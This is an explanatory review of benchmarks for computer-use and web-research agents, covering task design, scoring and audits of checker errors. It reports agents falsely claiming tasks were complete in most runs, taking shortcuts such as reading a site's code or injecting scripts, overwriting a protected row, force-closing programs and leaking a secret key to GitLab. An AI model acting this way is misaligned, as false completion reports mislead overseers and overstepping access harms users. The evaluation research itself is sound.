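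| Time for a person | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

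None of the four completed any of the 17 tasks in the longest group. This could be chance, since an agent that completed 14% of tasks regardless of length would still have about an 8% chance of completing none of the 17. But completion rates also dropped in the next-longest group, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### Why more computation finished few extra tasks

The designers conclude that extra computation increases partial credit more than it increases the number of finished tasks. GPT-5.5 earned about half of the available credit with 37,000 output tokens per task but finished only 13.0% of the tasks. Raising its step limit from 150 to 500 left strict completion at about 14%.

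Partial scores can be much higher than completion rates, partly because an agent must pass every checkpoint to complete a task. Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints and the agent has the same independent chance of passing each one. Raising that chance from 50% to 80% adds 30 points to the partial score, but the chance of passing all 27 is still only 0.2%. Raising it from 94% to 97% adds only 3 points to the partial score but increases the chance of finishing from 19% to 44%. Real checkpoints aren't independent, since an agent may do one task almost perfectly and get nowhere on another, but the last few errors still matter most for strict completion.

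More steps also can't help an agent that treats an unfinished task as complete. GPT-5.5 labelled reports of the runs, and people verified the labels. Of GPT-5.5's own 108 runs, 83% contained a premature stop or a false claim of completion, and only one was substantially limited by steps or time. Such limits affected more of Opus 4.7's runs (24%), but 80% of all its runs contained a premature stop or false claim.

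The comparison between models fits the designers' conclusion less well. Opus 4.8 used six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5 and scored 5.3 points higher on partial credit but 7.6 points higher on strict completion. On the tasks they left unfinished, Opus averaged about 43% and GPT-5.5 about 42%, so nearly all of Opus's lead in partial credit came from finishing more tasks. The models differ in much more than token use, so this comparison doesn't show that the extra computation caused the gain.

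### Four tasks, step by step

The reimbursement task resembles the invented expense claim but is far longer. The user attended NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, gave a talk at Stanford, and wants to claim the registration, flights and accommodation. The designers traced one run of 493 steps across five applications:

- At step 9, the agent reads the account codes in the reimbursement policy, such as 10120 for conference airfare.
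- From step 10, it looks through emails with receipts and tickets. At step 102, it opens the Airbnb receipt mentioned earlier, which has a total of $2,353.99.
- At step 139, it opens an old expense report to find the user's employee number and cost centre.
- At step 249, it filters the bank records and finds the two flight charges and two Airbnb charges.
- At step 274, it runs a Python script that puts screenshots of the evidence into three documents.
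- At step 290, it fills in the general information on the claim form, and then adds five expense lines.
- At step 492, it submits the claim.

The claim scored 0.76. It had minor errors in the locations for the daily allowance, and its attachments lacked a few images. The agent probably left out the images around step 274, when it assembled the documents, and entered the wrong locations after step 290, when it filled in the expense lines. Neither error stopped the form from going through. The agent had about 200 steps to open the attachments and compare them with the policy, but it submitted the claim without fixing the errors.

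In the purchase-order task, an accountant's form lists requests from several teams, and a manager has posted the approval rules in TeamChat. While the agent reads the requests, new messages arrive. One grants an exception for a camera, and another raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different approved vendor. The agent has to notice each message, work out which of its earlier decisions are now wrong, and change them.

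The models failed at different points. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet's structure intact but missed a late approval for a Salesforce purchase. GPT-5.5 failed when it wrote the results, because it edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases. MiniMax M3 picked up some of the late corrections but made both mistakes. A score for the whole task would not show that Opus needed to monitor the chat better and GPT-5.5 needed to check the spreadsheet.

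The pop-up task should be much simpler. The agent has to find a Paris hotel on a travel site and select its Deluxe Suite, but an advertisement keeps moving across the search results. The agent takes a screenshot and correctly locates the Close button, but the advertisement moves before the agent clicks, so the click misses. In the run the designers illustrate, the advertisement appears at the upper right, then the lower left, then the middle right, and the agent repeatedly fails to close it.

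Agents are slow enough for this to matter. *OSWorld-Human* found that they could take tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few, mostly because of model calls for planning and reflection. In *OSWorld-Gold*, a workshop version of the same study, late steps could take three times as long as early ones. So a moving target becomes harder to hit later in a task, and thinking longer about the screenshot delays the click further.

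Opus 4.7 got past the advertisement and reached the checkout page. The designers therefore overstate the problem, at least for this task, when they describe the delay as a structural limit of agents that work from screenshots, which no amount of reasoning can overcome. GPT-5.5 also reached the checkout page and received full marks, but it did so by reading the website's code, finding the site's internal addresses, and opening the page through them.

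In the FreeCAD task, the agent has to rebuild a support bracket in a 3D design program from an engineering drawing and a reference picture. It takes 202 steps. At step 58 it studies the dimensions, and at step 76 it decides to build the part with a Python script. The first complete model, at step 126, is recognizable but has the wrong proportions. The agent compares it with the picture, rewrites the script twice, and checks the result by eye at step 173. By step 200 it has exported the file and confirmed that the file exists.

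The part scored 0.35. Individual holes and the overall size were mostly right, but the main cylinder's diameter and the U-shaped slots were wrong. The agent should have caught these errors in its revisions from step 126 onwards, but a picture can only show that a cylinder looks too thin, not that its diameter is a few millimetres off. The designers found that agents on this task didn't keep a stable record of which dimension belonged to which feature. With such a record, the agent could have measured its model against the drawing.

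### Hidden state and unrepaired mistakes

To find out which demands caused failures, the designers labelled runs by Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3. For each demand that a task makes, a run gets one of three labels:

- Handled means the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it, possibly with a workaround that suits the task.
- Blocked means it reached the difficulty and failed because of it.
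- Untested means it never got that far, failed for an unrelated reason or took a shortcut around the difficulty.

These labels can differ from the score. Opus 4.7 asked the simulated user about the $6,000 shortfall in the visa application, obtained a corrected certificate and submitted the form. The run lost points only because of a problem in the checker, so it counts as Handled. In a task that requires playing Chrome's dinosaur game, GPT-5.5 reached a passing score by inserting a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys, so its run counts as Untested for reacting to a moving screen. GPT-5.5 completed half of the six tasks with moving screens, but that is weak evidence that it can react quickly.

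The designers conclude that all the agents were weak at recovering and maintaining hidden state, meaning information that the task depends on but the instructions don't supply, such as the employee number in the reimbursement task. They count related difficulties as part of this weakness, such as tracking many items, choosing between conflicting sources and keeping up with changes.

The average scores support this conclusion less strongly. Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 50.4% on tasks that require inferring hidden state, compared with 43.9% on tasks that need visual precision. The conclusion and the scores can both be right, because a task's score also reflects errors unrelated to hidden state. But the conclusion then rests mostly on judgements about why each run failed, which are harder to check than scores.

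The agents spent little effort correcting mistakes. The designers divided runs into five-step windows and classified the main activity in each. Locating things on the screen took 15.5% of the effort, working out how tools behave 13.8%, and verification 9.8%. Recovery and repair together stayed below 7% for every model. Opus 4.7 spent less than 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair.

The agents' completion rates rule out the possibility that the share is low because they make few mistakes. Fixing mistakes quickly could also produce a low share, but in many runs the agents either missed an error or noticed it without changing the plan. As the earlier arithmetic on long tasks showed, more repair could in principle help a lot, but only if the agent finds the right mistakes. More retrying and checking is not enough, since Opus 4.7 got caught in repeated retries or checks in 91% of its runs.

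A run with a full score can still contain a problem. In one task, Sonnet 4.6 completed a machine learning project and uploaded the code to GitLab, a site for sharing software, including a secret access key it had seen in the code. The run received full marks, although a separate safety check recorded the leak. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their 216 runs, for example by changing system settings or forcing programs to close.

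### Tasks that are easy for people

Agents also struggle with many tasks that people finish quickly, which suggests that length is not the only cause of failure. The designers counted a task as easy for people if it takes them less than 30 minutes, and as easy for agents if five models had an average partial score above 0.7. Only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents, while 44.4% were hard for agents, with an average score below 0.3.

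These percentages come from very few tasks. Together with the figures for the longer tasks, they fit a split of 9 easy, 61 medium and 38 hard tasks, so 11.1% is one task out of nine. The five models also included weak ones, so an average above 0.7 is difficult to reach on any task.

The completion rates by length are stronger evidence. Opus 4.7 finished 20.0% of tasks that take people under 45 minutes. Under Ord's model of constant risk per minute, it should finish at most 4% of tasks that take at least twice as long, but it finished 16.7% of those that take 90 to 137 minutes. Some tasks must therefore be much harder than others for reasons unrelated to how long they take a person. The moving pop-up is one such reason, since a person can close it almost without thinking.

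The number of calls a task takes could account for the overall drop in scores from the first OSWorld to OSWorld 2.0, but not for the differences within OSWorld 2.0 between tasks that take people different amounts of time. Leading agents completed 79% to 83% of the tasks in the first OSWorld, which take about 30 calls. If each call carried the same risk of failure, they would complete 8% to 14% of tasks that take 318 calls, which is close to their actual scores on OSWorld 2.0.

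The number of calls an agent makes can also be out of proportion to the time a person needs for the same task. About four-fifths of runs on the tasks that were easy for people took more than 150 steps. Some of these runs were long because the agent struggled, since an agent that misses the Close button has to try again. A high number of steps is therefore not always the original cause of a failure.

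### Progress through dependent subgoals

The failure labels in OSWorld 2.0 required a separate analysis after the runs. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes progress in the score. NVIDIA released the benchmark in September 2026 with 305 tasks and 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task. Later subgoals depend on earlier ones. In one task, the agent prepares a spreadsheet with a chart, a written report, and a slide presentation that reuses the chart. If the agent never creates the chart, the presentation is also incomplete, but the subgoals show that the failure began with the chart.

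Annotators spent more than 5,000 hours labelling the steps of existing runs. They recorded which subgoal each step was for, whether the subgoal was possible, and whether the step made progress or completed it. The researchers used these labels to test AI judges and chose GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. It agreed with people 94.1% of the time on whether an agent had completed a subgoal, close to the 95.6% agreement between independent annotators. It was much worse at judging whether a step had made progress, scoring 74.7 out of 100 on a measure where people scored 94.1. The figures for whole tasks are therefore more reliable than those for individual actions.

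The next table shows results for six of the 14 models. A task counts as completed if the agent meets all the subgoals that people considered possible.

| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Possible subgoals completed (%) | Clicks that made progress (%) | Drags and pointer moves that made progress (%) | Average steps spent on an impossible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 74.3 | 12.1 |
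| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 44.9 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7 | 85.6 | 89.0 | 73.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8 | 93.1 | 86.9 | 66.5 | 17.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1 | 78.2 | 72.4 | 53.9 | 22.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9 | 52.5 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 80.7 |

The first four models are within about nine tasks of each other, so their order means little. GPT-5.6 Sol completed more subgoals than Opus 4.8 but slightly fewer whole tasks, because the subgoals it missed were spread over more tasks.

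Clicking is still a serious weakness for MiniMax M3, which sometimes missed the button when trying to close a window. It had scored 75.2% on the first OSWorld, so a good score on short tasks didn't guarantee dependable clicking on longer, less familiar ones. The Claude and GPT models rarely misclicked, although dragging was harder for them.

Completed tasks could also include a lot of wasted work. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. Sonnet 5 spent an average of almost 40 steps on subgoals that couldn't be completed, four times as many as Opus 5. An agent that persists this long can use up the budget it needs for the rest of the task.

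Opus 4.8 did far better on OSWorld-Pro than on OSWorld 2.0. It completed 83.5% of the OSWorld-Pro tasks that required at least four applications, so switching between programs can't by itself explain its 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0. OSWorld-Pro tasks are shorter, averaging 67 steps for Opus 4.8, and their goals specify more of what the agent has to produce. OSWorld 2.0 also has more checkpoints, many of which require exact values. Because the benchmarks differ in so many ways, the two scores don't show how much hidden state or task length contributes to failure.

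### Recognizing what changed on the screen

An agent can repair a mistake only if it understands what its last action did. Pillai and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, built Desktop-Delta Bench to test this understanding separately from planning and clicking. They recorded people working in about 15 Linux programs and made 2,013 test items from the recordings. Models answer these items without controlling a computer.

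In 463 items, the model receives three shuffled screenshots and has to put them in chronological order. In 105 of these, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model has to reject it without being warned that it might be there. This resembles an agent looking at an old window or the wrong version of a file during a run. In the other 1,550 items, the model sees the screen before and after one action and has to identify the action and its details, such as where the click landed or what text was typed.

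The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, put 65.1% of the ordinary sets of three screenshots in the right order. Putting all three in random order would be right 16.7% of the time. In sets with an unrelated screenshot, Claude Opus 4.8 found it 97.1% of the time but also ordered the other two correctly in only 51.4% of cases. Two screenshots have only two possible orders, so once it had found the unrelated one, it ordered the others barely better than chance. Telling models what the task was helped them find the unrelated screenshot but slightly reduced their accuracy on the ordinary sets.

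Models identified some actions much better than others. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false identifications, the best score was 0.96 for clicks, 0.95 for typing, 0.75 for drags and 0.66 for keyboard commands. Even the best model named the exact keys in only 46.4% of keyboard commands. Keyboard commands may leave little visible trace. Saving a file, for example, may change only one character in the window's title bar, so an agent that looks only at the screenshot can easily miss whether the save worked.

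The ordering test is artificial in one respect, because a harness normally gives an agent its screenshots in order. Its results also don't closely track success on longer tasks. Sonnet 5 and MiniMax M3 had almost the same overall accuracy at ordering (39.3% and 39.1%) but completed 76.4% and 28.9% of the tasks on OSWorld-Pro. Their average scores differed more on the test of single actions, at 0.754 and 0.633. That fits the idea that agents need to recognize the effects of their actions, but MiniMax M3's poor clicking could explain much of the gap in completed tasks.

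## Web research tasks that end in a finished document

In OSWorld 2.0, the receipts and messages an agent needs are on websites the designers built. Many office jobs start with only an instruction, such as a request for a slide deck on a topic, and the agent has to find the facts on the open web, choose among them and arrange them in a file. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) presented KNOWS, a benchmark of such jobs.

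### Task design and checks

KNOWS, published in September 2026, has 110 tasks. Of these, 45 end in a spreadsheet, 40 in a slide deck and 25 in a text document, all made in Google's online office programs. The tasks come from 22 templates with five versions each. One template asks for a teaching presentation, such as one on the history of video games or on Mercury.

Each task requires at least five pieces of information from at least two websites. It also has a visual or spatial requirement, such as an image on the right of each slide with a credit beneath it. The instructions average 204 words. The researchers made one example document for each template, which took them a median of 2.3 hours.

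Every task has its own checking program, with an average of 5.9 checkpoints and 24.6 pass-or-fail steps. The program reads many properties directly from the file, such as whether a heading is bold, a column exists or two boxes overlap, and compares names and prices with reference values. AI models judge properties that are hard to check with a rule, such as whether a photo shows the right object or a summary matches the page it cites. In about two thirds of the tasks, the program also checks which pages the agent visited, because the agent might fill in facts from memory.

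Claude Code drafted the checking programs, and people corrected them until the programs accepted the model documents. The researchers then looked at how the programs scored documents made by Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, and fixed the mistakes they found. An expert who had not worked on the programs agreed with 82 of 100 sampled verdicts.

### Four scores for one spreadsheet

Suppose a task has C checkpoints. Checkpoint j has Sⱼ steps, and the agent passes kⱼ of them. Gill and colleagues calculate four scores for the task:

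- Success rate (SR) is 1 if the agent passes every step and 0 otherwise.
- Average successful checkpoints (ASC) = number of checkpoints with kⱼ = Sⱼ, divided by C
- Average checkpoint fraction (ACF) = (k₁/S₁ + … + k_C/S_C) / C
- Step fraction (SF) = (k₁ + … + k_C) / (S₁ + … + S_C)

SR measures strict completion, and ACF and SF are two kinds of partial score. ASC is stricter than ACF and SF because it counts only the parts of the document that are entirely right.

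In one task, a user wants a spreadsheet for choosing wedding colours. The agent has to find at least three articles and take at least ten shades of purple, yellow or orange from them. The spreadsheet must list each colour's name beside a link to the article, a cell filled with the shade and a link to a paint shop. A table below must show photographs of decorations in each colour, and a second tab must contain ten palettes of three colours.

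The task and its checks are real, but the following run is invented. The agent makes all its mistakes after it has found good articles, the right colour codes, a paint for every shade and suitable photos.

| Checkpoint | What happens in the spreadsheet | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour names | Correct | 5 of 5 |
| Article links | Correct | 4 of 4 |
| Colour cells | The fills start one row too low, so each shade is beside the wrong name | 1 of 4 |
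| Paint shop links | Two links are missing | 3 of 4 |
| Decoration photos | The cells show web addresses instead of pictures | 3 of 5 |
| Palettes | Correct | 5 of 5 |

The agent misplaced the shades, lost two links between the browser and the spreadsheet, and displayed the photos wrongly. It scored 0.78 on SF, 0.77 on ACF and 0.50 on ASC. But a couple using the list would see "mustard" next to a purple cell and have to check every row, which could take longer than starting again. The step scores don't reflect this because they count a shifted column of colours as three failed steps out of 27.

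Comet produced a real slide deck with an ACF of 0.54, an SF of 0.59 and an ASC of only 0.14. Tasks in KNOWS have between four and nine checkpoints, so 0.14 must mean Comet fully met one of seven checkpoints. It met more than half of the individual requirements, but its errors were spread over nearly every part of the deck. Gill and colleagues call the deck a visual mess and practically unusable. In other tasks, Comet buried a document's content in deeply nested bullet points, put formulas in the wrong cells of a spreadsheet, and failed to draw the spreadsheet's charts properly.

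Strict completion has the opposite problem, because a document can fail over something trivial. One task requires certain links in a reference list to be coloured "dark cyan 1", though the list would be just as useful with those links in a similar shade. The checker can also make mistakes. If it wrongly rejected 5% of correct steps, a flawless document with 25 steps would pass only about 28% of the time. A success rate near zero therefore doesn't mean nearly every document is useless.

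### Results by model and input

Gill and colleagues ran three models from the first half of 2026 in BrowserGym, a general open-source harness for web agents. They also tested two AI browsers, which come with their own harnesses. In the table, "text" means the accessibility tree, and all figures are percentages averaged over the 110 tasks.

| Agent | SR | ASC | ACF | SF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, text | 0 | 20.6 | 41.9 | 38.0 |
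| DeepSeek V4 Pro, text | 0 | 12.6 | 31.1 | 26.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, text | 0 | 6.4 | 17.0 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.5, text and screenshots | 0 | 21.8 | 49.5 | 46.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, text and screenshots | 0 | 16.7 | 42.5 | 39.1 |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 0 | 21.6 | 45.4 | 40.6 |
| Comet with Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.7 | 35.4 | 70.0 | 64.7 |

Comet's 2.7% is three tasks, all of them text documents. No agent fully completed a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

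Screenshots helped both models that could use them, especially on slides, where GPT-5.5's ACF rose from 38.6% to 51.7% and Opus's from 20.3% to 54.8%. But GPT-5.5 completed hardly any more checkpoints overall, so most of the extra steps it got right didn't finish a part of the document. Opus's large gain is hard to attribute to better judgement of layout, because its ACF also more than doubled on text documents, and without screenshots it did worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro. It may have had trouble operating Google's editors from the tree.

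With the same model, Opus 4.7, Comet's ACF was 27.5 points higher than BrowserGym's. Gill and colleagues conclude that the harness matters as much as the model. The gap may be somewhat inflated, because they debugged the checking programs on Comet's documents and may have missed false negatives that affect only other agents. They also had to tell the AI browsers to continue without help when the browsers stopped to ask for it. A dedicated browser isn't always better. ChatGPT Atlas, which picks its own GPT agent, had a lower ACF than GPT-5.5 in BrowserGym with screenshots.

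### Which steps Comet failed

Comet failed 939 of the 2,697 steps in the failure analysis. In 667 cases, the check ran and rejected something. In another 158, the check couldn't run, usually because the content it needed was missing.

The other 114 steps required a record of visited pages that the researchers didn't have. The published scores seem to count these steps as failures, since Comet's overall pass rate with them included is 65.2%, close to its SF of 64.7%. Spreadsheet tasks contain 104 of them. A spreadsheet with one such step could not count as a full success, so Comet's 0% on spreadsheets may be partly a result of how the steps were scored.

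The next table shows the percentage of steps that Comet passed, grouped by how the program evaluated them. It excludes all checks of visited pages.

| Type of check | Text documents | Spreadsheets | Slides | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact comparison | 57 | 88 | 85 | 83 |
| Judgement by an AI model | 67 | 67 | 72 | 69 |
| Position or overlap | 100 | 78 | 56 | 65 |
| Approximate comparison | 72 | 63 | 66 | 65 |
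| Order and structure | 45 | 97 | 42 | 61 |

The low figure for positions on slides is consistent with the messy deck. The low figure for structure is largely due to a single template, which accounted for 84 of the 124 failures because Comet left out the slides the user had requested. Without that template, the pass rate for structure would be as high as 83%.

The paper's title suggests that finding information is the easier half of the work, but the step results only weakly support this. Comet passed about two thirds of the checks on retrieved information, roughly the same as its average for all steps. The 83% for exact comparisons doesn't measure retrieval, because those comparisons include formatting such as bold type. The retrieval checks also cover only the finished file, so they can't show whether the agent never found a missing price or found it but left it out.

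Results for one task can also differ a lot between attempts. Gill and colleagues had Comet repeat five tasks in Microsoft's online office programs. The score for an event poster rose from 100 to 175 out of 185, while the score for a lesson plan fell from 132 to 99 out of 145. Comet attempted each task only once in each program, so the differences could come from the program or from chance.

Newer agents may have more trouble with the research itself. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday requests that end in products such as travel plans, tables and reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each passing 54.55% of the tasks. A pass requires an overall score of at least 85% and no component below 3 out of 5, which is more lenient than the standard in KNOWS. Most of the points the best agents lost were for research, often because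 they claimed more than the cited page supported. Cheaper models lost more points in every category, mainly because files were missing or wrongly formatted and because they had not looked into what the user needed. The agents worked from a command line, where they could write a file directly instead of dragging boxes around a slide editor. Part of the difficulty in KNOWS may therefore come from operating the editor through a browser.

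### Research that never becomes a document

An agent can also fail by never starting the document. In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) often saw this in their benchmark of 200 long tasks across several live websites, released in April. They had GPT-5.4 create 90 of the tasks by chaining related pieces of browsing histories collected from 248 people. They wrote another 30 themselves and selected 80 hard ones that GPT-5.4 had generated from the same histories. Some tasks end in a spreadsheet or document, and others in a spoken-style summary or a set of open tabs.

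Tasks have an average of 6.1 criteria. An AI judge looks at all the screenshots and actions and decides on each criterion separately. This method agreed with people 92.6% of the time on whether a whole task had succeeded, compared with 75.2% for a judge that gave one verdict on the entire run.

With a limit of 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 met all the criteria in 44.5% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 in 33.5%. Opus completed 97.8% of the easy tasks but only 11.0% of the hard ones. In 6 of its 12 zero-score runs, it kept gathering information until the steps ran out and left the document empty. GPT-5.4 more often stopped too early. In 4 of its 7 zero-score runs, it wrote a detailed, sensible plan but ended the run after a few steps at most.

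Doubling the limit to 200 steps raised Opus's success rate to 76.5%, so many of its earlier failures were tasks it could complete with more steps. The higher limit did not help the small model Qwen3.5-9B on the hard tasks. Opus still failed 47 tasks, and at least 28 of those ended before it reached the new limit.

In one of the remaining failures, Opus had to plan a birthday weekend in New York. It spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates for every weekend in May, then filtered a list of Yankees home games. It never opened the pages for individual games to record prices and venues, and it used up all 200 steps without writing the plan. In a task on clinical trials, Opus opened seven or eight relevant pages, then switched to a script to fetch the data. The script didn't work, the document stayed empty, and the run scored zero.

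GPT-5.4 handled the transfer well when a user wanted a spreadsheet of ten knee surgeons in New York. It visited the surgeons' profiles and built the table in code, with tabs between columns and line breaks between rows. It then pasted the table into the spreadsheet in one action, and every entry landed in the right column. The run took 93 steps and met every criterion. Pasting one cell at a time would have given it dozens of chances to make the kind of row error in the invented wedding spreadsheet.

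The April scores are well out of date. In October, *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 scored 88.0% on Odysseys in a harness where the model works through terminal commands. GPT-5.5 had completed none of the KNOWS tasks in BrowserGym. The larger number of requirements in KNOWS can't easily explain this gap, since an 88% success rate on tasks with six independent requirements would correspond to about 60% on tasks with 25. But the harnesses were different, and KNOWS checks layout and formatting in much more detail, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gap comes from having to produce a document.

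### What live websites add and what they cost

On the live web, an agent has to choose among many sources, some of them wrong or irrelevant, and deal with pop-ups and pages that fail to load. Gill and colleagues decided against saving a fixed set of pages because doing so would have removed much of this difficulty.

When tasks use live websites, the correct answer can change. Huang and colleagues judged one set of finished outputs three times, each time against the current versions of the pages the agents had cited. The average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30, because prices, availability and other details on the websites had changed. When the researchers ran three agents again after 30 days and judged the new outputs promptly, they found no systematic decline, and the differences between agents were larger than the changes between runs. Live tests can therefore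 rank agents that run at the same time, but scores from different months are harder to compare.

Some tasks stop working altogether. *RMSWeb* (2026), a study of web agent training, dropped 55 of the 643 tasks in the older benchmark WebVoyager because changing the dates couldn't fix them. Websites also block automated visitors, which *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on different versions of websites, gives as one reason for avoiding the live web.

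Gill and colleagues tried to choose stable facts that appear on several websites. They have promised to check the web pages their programs depend on and to archive each version of the benchmark. Even so, one KNOWS task depends on current share prices, and another on which Chicago flats are available within a month. Controlled copies of websites avoid these problems. On the copies in *WebHarbor* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed 86.7% of 306 tasks, and later agents can attempt the same tasks on the same pages. But these tasks don't require an agent to decide which of the web's many sources to trust.

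## Audits of whether benchmarks score agents correctly

Checkers in benchmarks other than KNOWS also make mistakes. Auditors find these by re-examining recorded attempts or by testing a checker on attempts whose correct verdict they already know.

### A second look at 150 failures

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Of these, 57 came from the corrected version of OSWorld. The rest came from four web benchmarks:

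- WebArena uses working copies of a shop, a forum and similar sites.
- VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on images.
- WorkArena covers office work in ServiceNow, a business platform.
- AssistantBench asks questions that the agent has to research on the open web.

The audit dates from July 2026, but the web attempts come from a collection published in 2025, so most of the agents are fairly old.

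Each recorded failure was given one of four labels: genuine failure, false negative, broken task or unclear. A broken task was impossible as set, for example because the reference answer was out of date or the test environment blocked the agent. "Unclear" meant there wasn't enough evidence to decide.

GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet each labelled all 150 attempts independently. They disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure in 74 of them. Two groups of people then labelled those 74, plus 30 on which the models agreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. A majority vote settled the disagreements between the groups. For the other 46 attempts, the researchers kept the label both models had chosen.

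| Benchmark | Recorded failures | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Of the 150 failure verdicts, 15.3% were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). False negatives accounted for 10.7% of the verdicts, and broken tasks accounted for 4.7%.

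One false negative occurred in a WebArena task about a books forum, where the agent had to find which of the top ten posts recommended a single book. The agent correctly listed all five, but the checker, which compared its text with a stored answer, recorded a failure. One broken task, in OSWorld, required the agent to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

The broken tasks in AssistantBench are more debatable. In one, the agent was looking for a place to eat when DuckDuckGo returned an error and Google then required a test to prove it was human. An agent in everyday use would run into the same problem, so this could count as a genuine failure if the benchmark is meant to predict real use. Counting all five AssistantBench cases as genuine failures would lower the share of wrong verdicts to 12.0%.

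The samples for individual benchmarks are too small to rank them reliably. By the same interval method, WorkArena's true rate could be as high as 14%, and WebArena's could be anywhere from about 10% to 42%. A plausible cause of the difference is that WorkArena's checkers inspect database records, while WebArena's often compare text. OSWorld's checkers also inspect the final state, yet they rejected eight valid solutions that their designers hadn't anticipated.

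The labels are also uncertain. The two models gave the same verdict on 92.7% of attempts, but they would have agreed on about 75% by chance because most attempts were genuine failures. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71 for the two models, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the 104 attempts that people reviewed, kappa was 0.59 between the two human groups and only 0.19 to 0.32 between a human group and a model. These attempts were harder to judge, since they included all those on which the models had disagreed. Even so, the share of verdicts that each reviewer considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups. The interval of 10.4% to 22.0% reflects only the sample size, so the real uncertainty is larger.

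The models found more false negatives in the audit when they had screenshots. GPT-5.5 found 14 with them and 8 without, and Claude found 10 with them and 6 without.

A later audit, *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), also found errors in OSWorld's verdicts. Its AI checker gathers its own evidence, such as saved files, database entries and enlarged screenshots. On 814 recorded attempts from OSWorld, WebArena and the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, the checker contradicted the official verdict 81 times. A second AI model, which saw neither verdict, agreed with the new checker in 51 of these cases and with the official verdict in 20, and was unsure about the other 10. If the 51 are right, at least 6% of the official verdicts were wrong. This figure isn't comparable with the 15.3%, because the 814 attempts included successes as well as failures. In separate live runs on OSWorld, the new checker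 passed 28 attempts that the official one had failed, and about 18 of those official verdicts were wrong.

### Correcting a score

Suppose a benchmark records 60 successes in an agent's 100 attempts. If 10.7% of the 40 failures are false negatives, about 4.3 of them were really successes, and counting them raises the score to about 64%. If another 4.7% of the failures, or about 1.9, were on broken tasks, removing them leaves 98.1 attempts and a corrected score of 64.3 / 98.1, or about 65.5%.

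For a measured success rate s, a share f of false negatives among the failures and a share b of broken tasks, the formula is

Corrected score = (s + f(1 − s)) / (1 − b(1 − s))

With the same shares, a measured score of 20% would become about 30%. Scoring errors this large would matter a great deal when comparing two similar agents, but they couldn't explain most failures on a hard benchmark.

The correction assumes that the pooled error rates apply to the benchmark. With OSWorld's own rates, a measured 60% would become about 66.5%, and with WorkArena's it would stay at 60%. The correction also assumes that every recorded success is right. If 7% of the recorded successes were wrong, removing them would cancel out the false negatives that the correction adds back.

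The share of recorded failures that are false negatives should also grow as agents improve, because a checker can wrongly reject only correct work. In the example, the checker rejected 4.3 of 64.3 correct attempts, or about 6.6%. If it rejected the same proportion of correct work by an agent that actually succeeds 95% of the time, that agent would score about 89%, and more than half of its recorded failures would be false negatives. The correction for a leading agent on the original OSWorld could therefore be larger than the pooled rates would give.

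### Why the agents really failed

After removing the wrong and unclear verdicts, Dong and colleagues assigned a cause to each of the 122 genuine failures.

| Cause | Failures | Share | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking and feedback | 48 | 39.3% | Repeating an action that has no effect (36) |
| Planning | 43 | 35.2% | Going round in circles without finding a workable plan (20) |
| Execution and grounding | 17 | 13.9% | Choosing the wrong control or position (9) |
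| Can't tell which | 8 | 6.6% | |
| Other | 6 | 4.9% | |

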